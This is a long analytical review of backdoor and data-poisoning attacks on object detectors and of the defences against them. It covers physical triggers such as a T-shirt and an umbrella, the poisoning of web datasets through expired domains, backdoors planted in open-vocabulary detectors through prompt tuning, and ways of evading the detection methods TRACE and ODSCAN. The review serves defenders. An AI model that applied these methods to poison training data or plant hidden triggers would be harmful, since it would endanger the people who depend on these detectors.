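The paper defines this ASR as the proportion by which the box shrinks. But many of the figures match whole numbers out of 49, so they are probably the share of test cases in which the attack worked. If so, some of the differences are small. Simulating the paint's reflection in detail gave 47 successes, while assigning random reflection strengths gave 45. The detailed simulation may therefore matter less than the researchers suggest, although using one fixed strength gave only 39.

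The resizing attack had an average success rate of 92.7% across three detectors that use only LiDAR. On one of them, VoxelNet, the disappearance attack reached 95.3%. The extended version of *MOBA* also tested lower poison rates, and at 5%, resizing on VoxelNet still succeeded 70% of the time.

Chaturvedi and colleagues compared their attack with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which scored only 34% to 43%. But they ran that method, which was designed for large objects, with their own small plate, so the comparison does not cast doubt on the results with the cargo bag.

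### *Mirage* and the missing control

*Mirage* poisons 16 of 3,260 scans, a rate of 0.5%. Parsons and Li started with 250 points in a ball and moved them until a separate detector confidently reported a car there. They placed this cluster on correctly annotated cars in training and on pedestrians and cyclists in the tests.

For comparison, they repeated the whole process with randomly arranged points. The table gives the results on PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector:

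| Arrangement of points | Pedestrian or cyclist reported as a car | Disappeared with no car in its place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 73% | 26% | 99% |
| Random | 42% | 58% | 100% |

Optimising the points helped create the false car but made no difference to whether the detector lost the person. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. Parsons and Li copied each point four times, so the trigger added 1,000 points to a pedestrian who might return only a few dozen. Such a dense cluster could also confuse a clean detector, and they report no test of the trigger on one.

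The success rates also count cars detected with a confidence as low as 0.1. At that threshold on SECOND, another LiDAR detector, the random points succeeded more often than the optimised ones (56.5% against 47.5%), but at a threshold of 0.5 the optimised points did better (25.5% against 8%). The test on SECOND used a poison rate of 10%, so the headline poison rate of 0.5% applies only to PointPillars.

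### Does adding a camera help?

Many self-driving systems combine camera and LiDAR data in one network. MVX-Net, one such detector, projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attaches the visual features at that location to the point. It does not use the parts of the image where no point lands.

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that fusing camera images with LiDAR data protects a detector against ordinary camera triggers. Only a few of the trigger's pixels reach the detector, and they differ each time, so the pattern is harder for the network to learn. An attacker can get around this by using a trigger of a single colour and placing it on the part of the vehicle where the LiDAR points are densest. More of its pixels then get through, and they all look alike. *BadFusion* reports a much higher attack success rate (ASR) with this method than with earlier camera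 triggers. The attacker needs to poison only the camera images and annotations, not the LiDAR data.

*MOBA* tested the opposite case, in which the poisoned training data has a trigger in the LiDAR scans but not in the camera images. The table compares VoxelNet, which uses only LiDAR, with MVX-Net:

| Attack | Poison rate | LiDAR only | LiDAR and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 15% | 95.3% | 58.3% |
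| Resizing | 15% | 93.9% | 95.9% |
| Resizing | 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Resizing | 5% | 70% | 65% |

The camera seems to have kept many cars from disappearing, but it may have helped less than the ASR suggests. Although 42% of cars did not disappear, the disappearance attack cut MVX-Net's mean average precision (mAP) on triggered scenes by 99.8%. The mAP should have been much higher if the detector had found those cars correctly, so many of them probably had boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place. Against resizing, the camera clearly helped only at the 10% poison rate.

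Adding a camera therefore makes some attacks harder but does not reliably stop them, probably because the two sensors share one set of annotations. When the attacker deletes a car's box, the network learns to ignore the car in both the LiDAR scan and the camera image. Two separate detectors, trained on annotations from different suppliers, would not share this weakness, but these experiments did not test that design.

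### Triggers that people notice before the attack

A physical trigger usually has to be in place before the victim arrives, which gives other people time to notice and remove it. *BadFusion* criticises the cargo bag and the exercise ball for this reason, since both visibly change the car's shape. The criticism is fair for the ball, but a cargo bag on a roof is ordinary, though conspicuous, and few people would report it.

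The heated sign looks the same to the eye whether it is hot or cold, so an attacker could leave it in place for weeks and switch it on when the target approaches. A tester who drove past while it was off would find nothing wrong. Testers should therefore try suspicious objects at several temperatures.

People may also discover the backdoor because a harmless object activates it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the cargo bag with a suitcase or a cardboard box, the detector still missed the car in 76% of scans, so it could miss a car carrying ordinary luggage on its roof. The decal in *MOBA* has a similar weakness, because the paper versions worked about half the time. Genuine "Baby on Board" signs might also activate the backdoor, and they are common enough that a road test could reveal the fault.

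*Mirage* has the most conspicuous trigger, although Parsons and Li describe it as inconspicuous. Their main result used points that started out in a ball 2 metres across. When the ball was 1.8 metres across or smaller, the detector rarely reported a car in place of the person. The device they propose to build is about 40 centimetres across, but it is meant to make the detector miss a cyclist, not mistake one for a car. They suggest that passers-by might take the device for a piece of art.

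## How well current defences find or remove these backdoors

The checks available to a defender depend on what the supplier provides. A client who buys annotated images can inspect them before training. Someone who downloads a trained detector has only its weights. A customer of an online detection service has neither the training images nor the weights, but can examine each image submitted and the boxes returned.

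### Checking the training data

The most direct check compares the supplier's annotations with a second set, produced by a detector trained on trusted data or, at a higher cost, by another human annotator. The team matches boxes across the two sets by IoU and reviews any box that has no match or whose match has a different class. A script can find duplicate boxes and boxes of implausible size without a second set.

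The published results for such checks concern honest mistakes. Schubert and colleagues altered annotations at random, and Penquitt and colleagues looked for existing errors in the datasets. Whether an attacker's errors would stand out among honest ones depends on the type of error. The umbrella attack, for example, falsifies up to 3,645 annotations in COCO. The training set has about 860,000 boxes, so the error rates that Penquitt and colleagues measured imply roughly 2,600 honest wrong classes and 63,000 honest missing boxes. If the attacker relabels people as stop signs, the false labels make up more than half of all the wrong classes. If the attacker deletes the people's boxes, the deletions make up only one in 18 missing boxes.

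Sorting the missing boxes by what is in or next to them would make the pattern clearer, but neither group tried this on a poisoned dataset.

Annotation checks can't detect attacks that use correct annotations, such as the background patches of Cheng and colleagues. They detect *TransCAB* only if defenders run them on the resized images.

### Searching a trained model for its trigger

The largest set of tests on trained models comes from TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the programme did not cover the search for poisoned data because many organisations acquire models without seeing how they were trained. NIST built 19,264 models for the programme's competitions, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted software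 that had to decide, without human help, whether models it had not seen before contained backdoors. Two rounds, in August 2022 and February 2023, covered 918 object detectors in total.

ODSCAN, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, did best on detectors. It tries to reconstruct the trigger, and it needs the model's weights and a few clean images.

A detector with 80 classes has 6,320 possible pairs of a true class and a false one, so ODSCAN first uses the clean images to pick the few pairs that look most suspicious. For a pair such as "cat reported as dog", it places a trial patch on or near the cats and repeatedly adjusts the patch's colours and outline so that the boxes there change to "dog". At first it tries to change every box the detector proposes, but after a few steps it concentrates on the boxes whose "dog" confidence stands out. The patch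 must remain a polygon, which prevents the search from spreading faint noise across the whole image. ODSCAN reports a backdoor if the finished patch works often enough and the resulting boxes have high enough confidence.

This selectiveness saves a lot of time. The competition allowed ten minutes per model. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds, whereas scanners designed for image classifiers needed 50 hours on average.

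ODSCAN came first in the February 2023 round with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.926. This means that, given one backdoored and one clean model at random, it would give the backdoored one a higher suspicion score 92.6% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In the August 2022 round, which had only two detector designs and one dataset, ODSCAN scored 0.951 and finished just behind a customised version of itself. Across 594 models from the two rounds, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

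These figures are good, but half of the test models had a backdoor, which is presumably a far higher share than a buyer would encounter. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor and that the scanner correctly classifies 94% of backdoored models and 94% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch about nine of the ten backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 59 clean ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

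False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, partly because clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that the search can find patches that fool a clean detector more than half the time. Reconstructed versions of genuine triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time. Because the success rate alone can't distinguish these from the patches found in clean detectors, ODSCAN also considers confidence.

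The method also depends on what the trigger looks like. TrojAI's organisers pasted polygons, later with textures, into synthetic scenes and real photographs. Reese and colleagues defend the focus on patches because an attacker can attach one to a physical object, whereas a pattern covering the whole image would require changing the entire scene. They acknowledge that trigger reconstruction assumes a small, consistent trigger and may struggle with one that resembles ordinary data. A bear on a T-shirt is roughly a patch, although it folds and turns with the wearer, but a person under an umbrella is not.

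### The untested case against Django

Django (2023), which shares several authors with ODSCAN, is another method for reconstructing triggers. According to Zhao and colleagues, it adds random patterns to clean images and adjusts them until they cause the error. If the resulting pattern is unusually small, Django reports a backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues list Django among the three defences that their umbrella attack evaded, but they did not run Django. They argue that it must fail because it searches for a local, visible and fixed trigger, while their trigger is a spatial relation between two objects.

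The argument is plausible but incomplete. The network learned the relation from pictures, so a search that adjusts pixels around a person's head might produce a pattern that works like an umbrella. The pattern would probably be large, since the umbrella's box has to be wider than the person's. A rule that flags small patterns could then miss it, but a different rule might catch it. Only a test could settle this, like the one in which Wang and colleagues found that a scanner for small triggers failed on whole-image backdoors.

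### Retraining on clean images

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further on clean images. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but because clean images don't contain the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors during retraining and the loss doesn't directly penalise it. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Dunnett and colleagues tested this with 50 and 100 clean photographs of road signs, about 2% and 4% of their training set. They repeated each test ten times with different photographs. They also tried a variant called sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

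Neither version was reliable. In most cases, BadDet+ still hid more than 40% of triggered signs. For misclassification, the older BadDet attack generally survived better than BadDet+, even though BadDet needs only poisoned data. The only clear success was the sharpness-aware version against BadDet on FCOS.

BadDet's generation and disappearance attacks and the background patches of Cheng and colleagues survived retraining on thousands of clean images, so the small number of images doesn't fully explain why backdoors survive retraining. A buyer therefore can't assume that ordinary retraining will remove a backdoor.

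Retraining should work much better if the defender knows the trigger, because correctly annotated images of it penalise the backdoor during training. Results from language models support this: Reese and colleagues describe a method that reconstructed trigger words and used them to remove backdoors, cutting the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. The equivalent for a detector would be retraining on photographs of people in the bear shirt with their boxes restored, but the defender would first have to discover that the shirt was the trigger.

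TrojAI also held competitions for removing backdoors, but only from image classifiers and language models. Its final report calls complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Comparing the two stages of a detector

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) uses module-inconsistency analysis, which looks for disagreement between parts of the detector. In Faster R-CNN, for example, if a poisoned second stage treats a person as background, the first stage may still propose a region around them. A consistent conflict between the two stages would suggest where the backdoor is, and the defender could then repair that part.

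According to Dunnett and colleagues, the method needs only clean data but doesn't carry over to other types of detector. YOLO and DETR, for example, have no separate proposal stage to compare. This limits the method's value against the T-shirt attack, which worked best on one-stage detectors. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues knew of no other removal method designed specifically for object detectors. *ODPure*, also from 2026, is another attempt at removal.

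### Detector Cleanse and the umbrella

Run-time defences try to detect images that contain a trigger, without changing the model. Chan and colleagues proposed one of the first such defences for object detection, Detector Cleanse, alongside their BadDet attacks.

The method mixes features from other objects into each detected box and measures the entropy of the resulting class probabilities. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. Adding parts of a bicycle or a sofa to an ordinary dog should raise the entropy. If a trigger is forcing the prediction "person", the probabilities should hardly change, so the entropy stays unusually low. A disappearance trigger should make it unusually high.

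In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Detector Cleanse because its official code was not available. Their version, described in the paper's supplementary material, mixes each box with 100 clean samples and flags the image if the average entropy is below 0.25 or above 0.85. They set these limits using 500 clean images. The researchers also criticise the method for assuming that the defender knows which type of attack to expect.

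Zhao and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of the entropy-based defence on 30 samples for each variant of their umbrella attack. It flagged five of the misclassification samples (16.7%) and one of the disappearance samples (3.3%). With so few samples, the true rates could be as high as about 35% and 17%. The disappearance result is no better than chance, because the defence sets its limits two standard deviations from the average entropy of clean images and would flag about 5% of those images if entropy follows a bell curve.

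Their explanation is that the added features disturb the relation between the person and the umbrella, so the trigger stops working and the entropy looks normal, but they did not test this directly. The figure for disappearance may also be lower simply because a hidden person has no detected box to examine.

They also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. A small patch that controls the result would show up as a bright spot. In their misclassification example, the influence was spread naturally over the person and the umbrella, and in the disappearance example no relevant region stood out. This is weaker evidence than the 30-sample test because it rests on a few pictures. An analyst might also find it odd that an umbrella contributes to a "stop sign" detection, even if the map looks natural.

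### How TRACE uses changes in confidence

Zhang and colleagues developed TRACE to detect several types of attack without access to the detector's weights or training data. TRACE makes two kinds of change to each image and measures how much the detector's confidence varies.

TRACE first changes the background. Detectors rely partly on context, so they give a car higher confidence on a road than in the sky. TRACE faintly blends 30 unrelated scenes into the image, one at a time, and records the confidence of each detected object. Suppose a real person scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 on five of the versions. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.052. A trigger that the detector mistakes for a person might score 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance of only 0.0007. The backdoor has tied the trigger directly to the false class, so the background affects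 its score much less.

The most stable object in the image determines this part of the result, but some benign objects are also very stable. Stop signs, for example, look much the same everywhere, and detectors recognise them in almost any setting. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its reported class and ignores those that look similar enough. A person whom the detector labels "stop sign" would not resemble the reference, so TRACE would keep that person in the test.

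A disappearance attack leaves no false object whose confidence TRACE could track, so the second change puts something new into the foreground. TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at several places in the image, runs the detector and repeats this 50 times with different positions. In a clean image, the sign's confidence stays high almost everywhere. Close to a disappearance trigger, it drops sharply, because the backdoor makes the detector treat the surrounding area as background. When the sign covers the trigger completely, its confidence recovers, and the hidden object may reappear. High variance is therefore suspicious here, whereas low variance was suspicious in the background test. TRACE combines them into one score:

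suspicion = σ(variance when the foreground changes) − σ(variance when the background changes)

The function σ converts each variance to a number between 0 and 1. The foreground variance also includes any new detections that appear when the sign moves. TRACE flags the image if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Results and limits of TRACE

Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven attacks, including BadDet's four, the attack of Luo and colleagues, and BLINDING. The seventh used two ordinary objects that appear together, which the paper illustrates with a person and an umbrella. The table gives the AUC, which here measures how well a defence separates triggered images from clean ones:

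| Detector and dataset | TRACE, average of seven attacks | TRACE, two ordinary objects | Detector Cleanse, average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| DETR, COCO | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DETR, VOC | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5, synthetic traffic signs | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

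TRACE clearly beat Detector Cleanse, but it did worse on the trigger that most resembles everyday life. According to the supplement, this is because the objects are both the trigger and normal parts of the scene. SCALE-UP, another defence, relies on triggered images giving steadier results than clean ones when their pixel values increase. This difference was reversed for the two-object trigger, which uses ordinary objects. SCALE-UP's AUC was between 0.28 and 0.37, so it usually scored clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones.

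The team also made sure that every attack they tested succeeded more than 90% of the time. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but attacks with filmed objects are often less reliable. If a shirt's folds or the viewing angle make the backdoor's effect fluctuate, the detector's confidence may fluctuate too, and TRACE may lose the signal it relies on.

An attacker who controls training can also prepare for TRACE. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with an extra loss term that made triggered images react to TRACE's changes more like clean ones. In one disappearance test, the AUC fell to 0.58, not far above guessing, while the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that such attacks fail because evading TRACE weakens the backdoor, but an attacker might accept that success rate.

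Speed is another obstacle. The recommended settings require about 80 runs of the detector for each image. At 6.3 milliseconds per run, the YOLOv5 speed recorded in *Detector Collapse*, this takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Processing several versions of the image at once would reduce the delay but require more hardware. A security team could check a sample of stored frames instead, but would have to handle false alarms. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so flagging 1% of clean ones would produce over 1,000 alarms.

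Input processing that needs less computation has not worked well either. Dunnett and colleagues tried compressing images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail and might damage a trigger. At the most favourable setting, the BadDet+ misclassification attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. No setting substantially reduced the attack's success without also significantly reducing ordinary accuracy.

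### Which defences have faced a real object

Few of these tests used an everyday object in front of a camera:

| Defence | Trigger | Real object on camera? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Polygons | No, pasted | AUC of 0.93 and 0.95 |
| TRACE | Patches | No, pasted | AUC mostly above 0.8 |
| TRACE | Two ordinary objects in COCO or VOC | Yes, in photographs | AUC of 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Detector Cleanse | Person under an umbrella | Yes | Flagged 5 of 30 and 1 of 30 |
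| Saliency maps | Person under an umbrella | Yes | No suspicious region in the examples |
| Retraining on clean images | Bear T-shirt | Yes, on video | ASR fell from 99.0% to 78.5% |

Zhao and colleagues don't say whether their 30 samples were video frames or COCO photographs, but the people and umbrellas in them were real, because the attack never edits an image. The T-shirt result is the only one in the table that clearly comes from video, and that experiment was not designed to test a defence.

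Doan and colleagues also found that the defences they tried were inadequate against backdoors with physical triggers. The measurements on real objects are discouraging, but they cover mainly older or general-purpose defences. ODSCAN and TRACE, which did best on pasted triggers, have not been comparably tested on video of a shirt or an umbrella, so we can't assume they would keep their high scores there or fail as Detector Cleanse did.

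The bear shirt would be a particularly useful test for ODSCAN. The backdoor responds to the bear and the blue fabric together, so a reconstructed patch with only one of them might not trigger it. It is unclear whether TRACE would reveal the hidden wearer by moving a stop sign around the frame. The shirt covers a large area, and a small sign might not block enough of it to make the person reappear, though the detector's confidence in the sign could still drop near the shirt.

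Raj and colleagues instead searched for everyday objects from the start. Their method for face-recognition networks first reconstructs a rough pattern that causes the error. It then searches a library of hats, sunglasses, masks and similar items for the best match to that pattern, and pastes that item onto clean faces to test whether it causes the error too. The library held objects similar but not identical to the attacker's, as a real defender's would.

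The search often found something that activated the backdoor even when it missed the exact trigger. When the trigger was a combination of two accessories, the correct combination was among the first five guesses only 20% of the time, but the objects the search found activated the backdoor in 89% of images on average. That may be enough for a defender who wants to know whether a model is safe.

Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the method had an AUC of 0.817, and at the reported threshold it flagged half of the clean ones. The researchers suggest that these networks had picked up accidental backdoors during training. A similar library of clothes, bags and signs might help with object detectors, but the defender would need a way to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness. The study also tested only accessories that were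 pasted into the images.

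## What a defender must assume about data suppliers

No current defence has reliably found an everyday object that triggers a backdoor, so a team that buys perception data also has to ask who could have planted the backdoor. Many parties usually handle the data. Cameras or web crawlers collect the images, people or software annotate them, and engineers merge them with other datasets. Someone then trains the detector, often starting from weights that another organisation published.

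| Step | Who could act | Kind of access | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming | Someone who leaves an object where the client films, or a filming contractor | Images only | Choose the annotations |
| Web crawling | Someone who controls a website that hosts some of the images | Images only | Change the captions or labels, or add images to the list |
| Outsourced annotation | An annotator or a manager at the annotation company | Annotations only | Put a trigger into the images |
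| Automatic labelling | The publisher of the labelling model | Annotations only | Put a trigger into the images, or stop people correcting the boxes |
| Merging | The publisher of a dataset that the client adds, or an engineer who handles the files | Images with annotations | Change how the client trains the detector |
| Training | An outside company, an insider, or someone who tampers with a software library | Training control | Influence tests that the client designs and runs independently |
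| Reusing weights | The publisher of a pretrained model | Supply of pretrained weights | Control the client's further training |

### From the camera to the merged dataset

A filming contractor can dress people in any shirt, but that is not enough for the T-shirt attack, because the detector learns to find the wearers if honest annotators draw boxes around them. A contractor with access only to the images would need a method that works even when the annotators are honest, such as hiding a different scene that appears when the image is shrunk.

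Web crawling gives an attacker the cheapest access to training data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). They also bought some expired domains, monitored the traffic for six months, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

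Someone who buys a domain controls the images hosted there but not their captions. To test whether controlling the images is enough to poison a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time. This shows that poisoning so few images can work, but the attack had no trigger and the model was not a detector. Datasets with bounding boxes are also less exposed if, like COCO, they are available as complete sets of image files.

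Dataset publishers can prevent such swaps by listing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. But harmless changes, such as a website saving its pictures in a new format, also change the hash. By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M, about 45% of the dataset, no longer closely matched the originals, so a user who discarded every image whose hash didn't match would lose much of the data.

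An annotation contractor must use a trigger that is already in the images, and the damage one person can do depends on their share of the work. An annotator who received a random tenth of COCO would see about 178 of the 1,779 images with a person under an umbrella, while colleagues annotated the other 1,600 or so correctly. A manager at a company that annotated the whole dataset could falsify the annotations for all 1,779.

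Many teams let an existing detector draw the first boxes and ask people to correct them. If that detector has a backdoor, it leaves out the same boxes that a dishonest contractor would delete, and the new detector may learn the backdoor from those omissions. For that to happen, the trigger would have to appear often in the client's images, and the reviewers would have to overlook the missing boxes. This risk is inferred from the umbrella attack, which did not involve automatic labelling.

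Merging datasets dilutes poisoned data. If 150 of the 5,000 images in a purchased dataset are poisoned, the poison rate is 3%, but it falls to 0.3% when the client adds 45,000 clean images. That is far below the rate in the T-shirt attack but still about twice the 0.14% that was enough for *TransCAB*. Merging can also make deliberately omitted boxes harder to notice. If one dataset has boxes for people and another only for vehicles, the combined dataset will contain many people without boxes even if nobody tampered with the annotations.

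### Training, libraries and reused weights

Whoever trains the detector can do everything a data supplier can and can also change the loss, as in BadDet+ and SPONGE. The attacker need not be an outside company, since NIST's current taxonomy of attacks (2025) includes third-party libraries in the source code that an attacker might control.

Libraries and pretrained models are both widely used. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 88.8% used open-source code to develop models and 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, while 24.3% said they used no third-party models.

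Someone who publishes a backdoored model can reach many victims but can't choose them. A burglar who wants to get past a specific camera would have to hope that its operator downloads that model. Retraining the downloaded model may also weaken the backdoor.

### Backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors

An ordinary detector recognises a fixed list of classes, whereas an open-vocabulary detector accepts class names as text, so a user can ask it to find forklifts without first training it on a "forklift" class. It learns this from large collections of images and text that few users could assemble, so most start with published weights.

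*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) is, by its own account, the first study of backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors. It assumes that a client with a few hundred annotated images hires a contractor to adapt Grounding DINO, a widely used detector of this kind, to the client's task. The contractor uses prompt tuning, which leaves the published weights unchanged and trains about 200,000 additional values that influence how the model processes images and class names. Conventional fine-tuning in the same study adjusted at least 21 million values.

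The contractor trains the additional values on both clean images and images with a small patch pasted onto objects. In the final version, the patch is a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the object's box. The table gives the results of the misclassification attack on six small datasets:

| Dataset | mAP before adaptation | mAP afterwards, clean images | mAP afterwards, triggered images | ASR |
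|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 79% |
| Aquarium | 28.3 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 88% |
| Aerial drone | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 83% |
| Shellfish | 48.9 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 75% |
| Thermal | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 92% |
| Mushrooms | 65.8 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 100% |

The client would see a better detector in every case, but the ASR is misleading for the last two datasets. Each dataset has at least two classes, and only objects outside the attacker's chosen class carried a patch. If all those objects had lost their true labels, mAP could not have exceeded 50. The detector must therefore have reported many mushrooms twice, once with each label.

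For disappearance attacks, Raj and Arora warn against relying on attack success rate, because a weaker method that barely responded to the trigger also scored 100%. The average precision for the targeted class is more informative. It fell by more than half on five datasets (from 83.5 to 6.8 on Vehicles, for example), but only from 39.8 to 35.2 on the drone images.

All the patches were digital, so the study doesn't show that a printed one would work. Comparing the hash of the base model with the publisher's is a common security check, but it misses this backdoor. The hashes match because the backdoor is in the additional values, which the client should treat as a separate untrusted model.

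Rewording the class name sometimes stopped the attack. Asking for "a bus" instead of "bus" cut the attack success rate from 79% to 4% and lowered mAP on clean images by only two points, but with "buses" the success rate was still 71%. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could overcome this defense by training with several wordings. A safer option is for the client to do the prompt tuning, which may be practical because each of their experiments ran on a single graphics card.

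In-house tuning would not remove a backdoor that was already in the base model. Raj and Arora consider it impractical for most attackers to poison pretraining data, but the work by Carlini and colleagues on expired domains makes this less certain. Raj and Arora's version of Grounding DINO had trained partly on GRIT, a dataset of images from COYO-700M and LAION-2B, and expired domains hosted some of the images in both. However, a domain buyer would control only the images, and Carlini and colleagues did not test whether changing them could plant a backdoor in a detector.

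### Getting the trigger in front of the camera

After the training data is poisoned, someone must still bring the trigger into view for the attack to work. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 6.6% of participants said third parties could access their training data, and 4.7%, or about 13 people, said third parties could access both kinds of data.

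These figures probably understate how exposed cameras are. Outsiders can submit input to most AI systems only if they are given a way to do so, but anyone can give a street camera input by walking past it. The survey covered all kinds of AI, and only 9.2% of participants worked for car makers or their suppliers. Some participants may also not have counted an annotation contractor as a third party with access.

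An attacker can also poison data before a company collects it. Among participants who said outsiders could not access their training data, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half their data from public sources.

The need to be at the scene does rule out some attackers. An annotator in another country can falsify labels but can't easily stand in front of the client's camera, so they would need an accomplice or a trigger that bystanders carry, such as an umbrella. The attacker also has to rely on an untested backdoor. Researchers can measure the ASR of their own attacks, but a supplier usually has neither the client's finished model nor the rest of the training data. A burglar wearing the trigger shirt would therefore have to walk past the camera to find out whether the attack had worked.

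### How realistic are the published attacks?

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes too powerful an attacker. Of the 32 backdoor papers they took from an earlier review, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. The study participants' companies tended to use either no public data or a great deal of it, so this middle range was the least common in practice. Even when a company takes half its data from the web, one attacker rarely controls that half.

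This criticism applies to BadDet, which poisoned 10% to 30% of the images, and even more to DETOUR, which poisoned up to 70%. It applies less to the T-shirt attack (about 3.5%), the umbrella attack (0.9% to 1.5%) and TransCAB (0.14%), because a supplier of a few thousand images could reach those rates in a dataset of moderate size.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that some had encountered poisoning outside research. Carlini and colleagues found no signs that anyone had exploited expired domains in two image-text datasets. The one suspicious domain in the smaller dataset belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

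The physical-trigger attacks on detectors described in earlier sections were all experiments. They show that such attacks are feasible, but not how often anyone attempts them. A lack of known cases is only weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because a successful disappearance attack looks like an ordinary missed detection, and investigators may never suspect the training data.

On this evidence, companies that supply or annotate images deserve the most attention. Their normal work gives them the necessary access, some attacks need only a small share of the data, and one dishonest employee in the right position may be enough. An outside trainer could do more damage, but a client can avoid that risk by training in-house, whereas few clients can annotate all their own data.

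### How many images to check

Suppose that 20 images in a dataset are poisoned, as in the main *TransCAB* experiment, and that a reviewer checks a random fraction *f* of the dataset. The chance that the check includes none of the 20 is approximately:

(1 − *f*)²⁰

The table applies this to the 14,041 images in that experiment. The last column gives the chance of including at least three poisoned images, which might be enough to show a pattern.

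| Share checked | Images checked | Includes none of the 20 | Includes at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 702 | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 1,404 | 12% | 32% |
| 20% | 2,808 | 1% | 79% |

The reviewer must check about 14% of the dataset, or 1,950 images, to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Poisoned images from larger attacks are much easier to sample. A 5% check of the T-shirt dataset would include about 28 of its 552 poisoned images.

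For the same number of images checked, a defender is more likely to find poisoned ones by checking each supplier's images before merging them. If all 20 poisoned images come from a supplier who delivered 1,000, a random check of 150 images from that delivery has only about a 4% chance of missing all 20, compared with 81% for a random check of 150 images from the merged dataset of 14,041.

These calculations assume that a reviewer who sees a poisoned image recognises it. If the chance of recognising each one is *r*, the chance of missing them all becomes:

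(1 − *f* × *r*)²⁰

With a 10% check and a reviewer who recognises half the poisoned images, the chance of missing them all rises from 12% to 36%. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten, the chance is 12% even after checking the whole dataset. For *TransCAB* images at full size, the recognition rate *r* is close to zero because the annotations match what the reviewer sees, so checking more images hardly helps.

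A reviewer can see that an object has no box, but honest annotators also miss objects. At the error rate Penquitt and colleagues measured, a 10% check of COCO would find about 6,300 honest omissions of reasonably large, clear objects. If an attacker had deleted boxes from 20 images, the same check would include about two of those images. A reviewer who only adds the missing boxes would repair both without realising they were connected.

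When reviewers correct an annotation error, they should also record who annotated the image, which delivery it came from, and what the object was wearing or carrying, so they can spot any pattern.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy explains attacks and possible defences but does not give buyers a procedure. It includes attackers who can't choose the labels, which corresponds to access to images only. It also covers attacks that alter labels, but does not list the ability to change only annotations as a separate capability.

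According to the taxonomy, cleaning the training data works better when a large share of it is poisoned, and most defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed patterns. NIST also cites research which found that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. For example, a detector might learn to associate helmets with construction workers, and the images alone would not prove whether someone had intended that.

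The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives more specific advice on suppliers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend that organisations:

- keep a signed record of where data came from and every later change, in a form that allows additions but no deletions or edits
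- use hashes to check that files have not changed in storage or transit
- have each person who revises the data sign the revision
- ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free from known compromised data
- stop training if the database fails its certificate check

These records make it much easier to trace a problem to its source, and they prevent anyone from swapping files unnoticed after delivery. They do not show that the images were annotated honestly. A contractor who deletes boxes can still sign the result, and a supplier that has unknowingly passed on poisoned images can truthfully certify that it knows of none.

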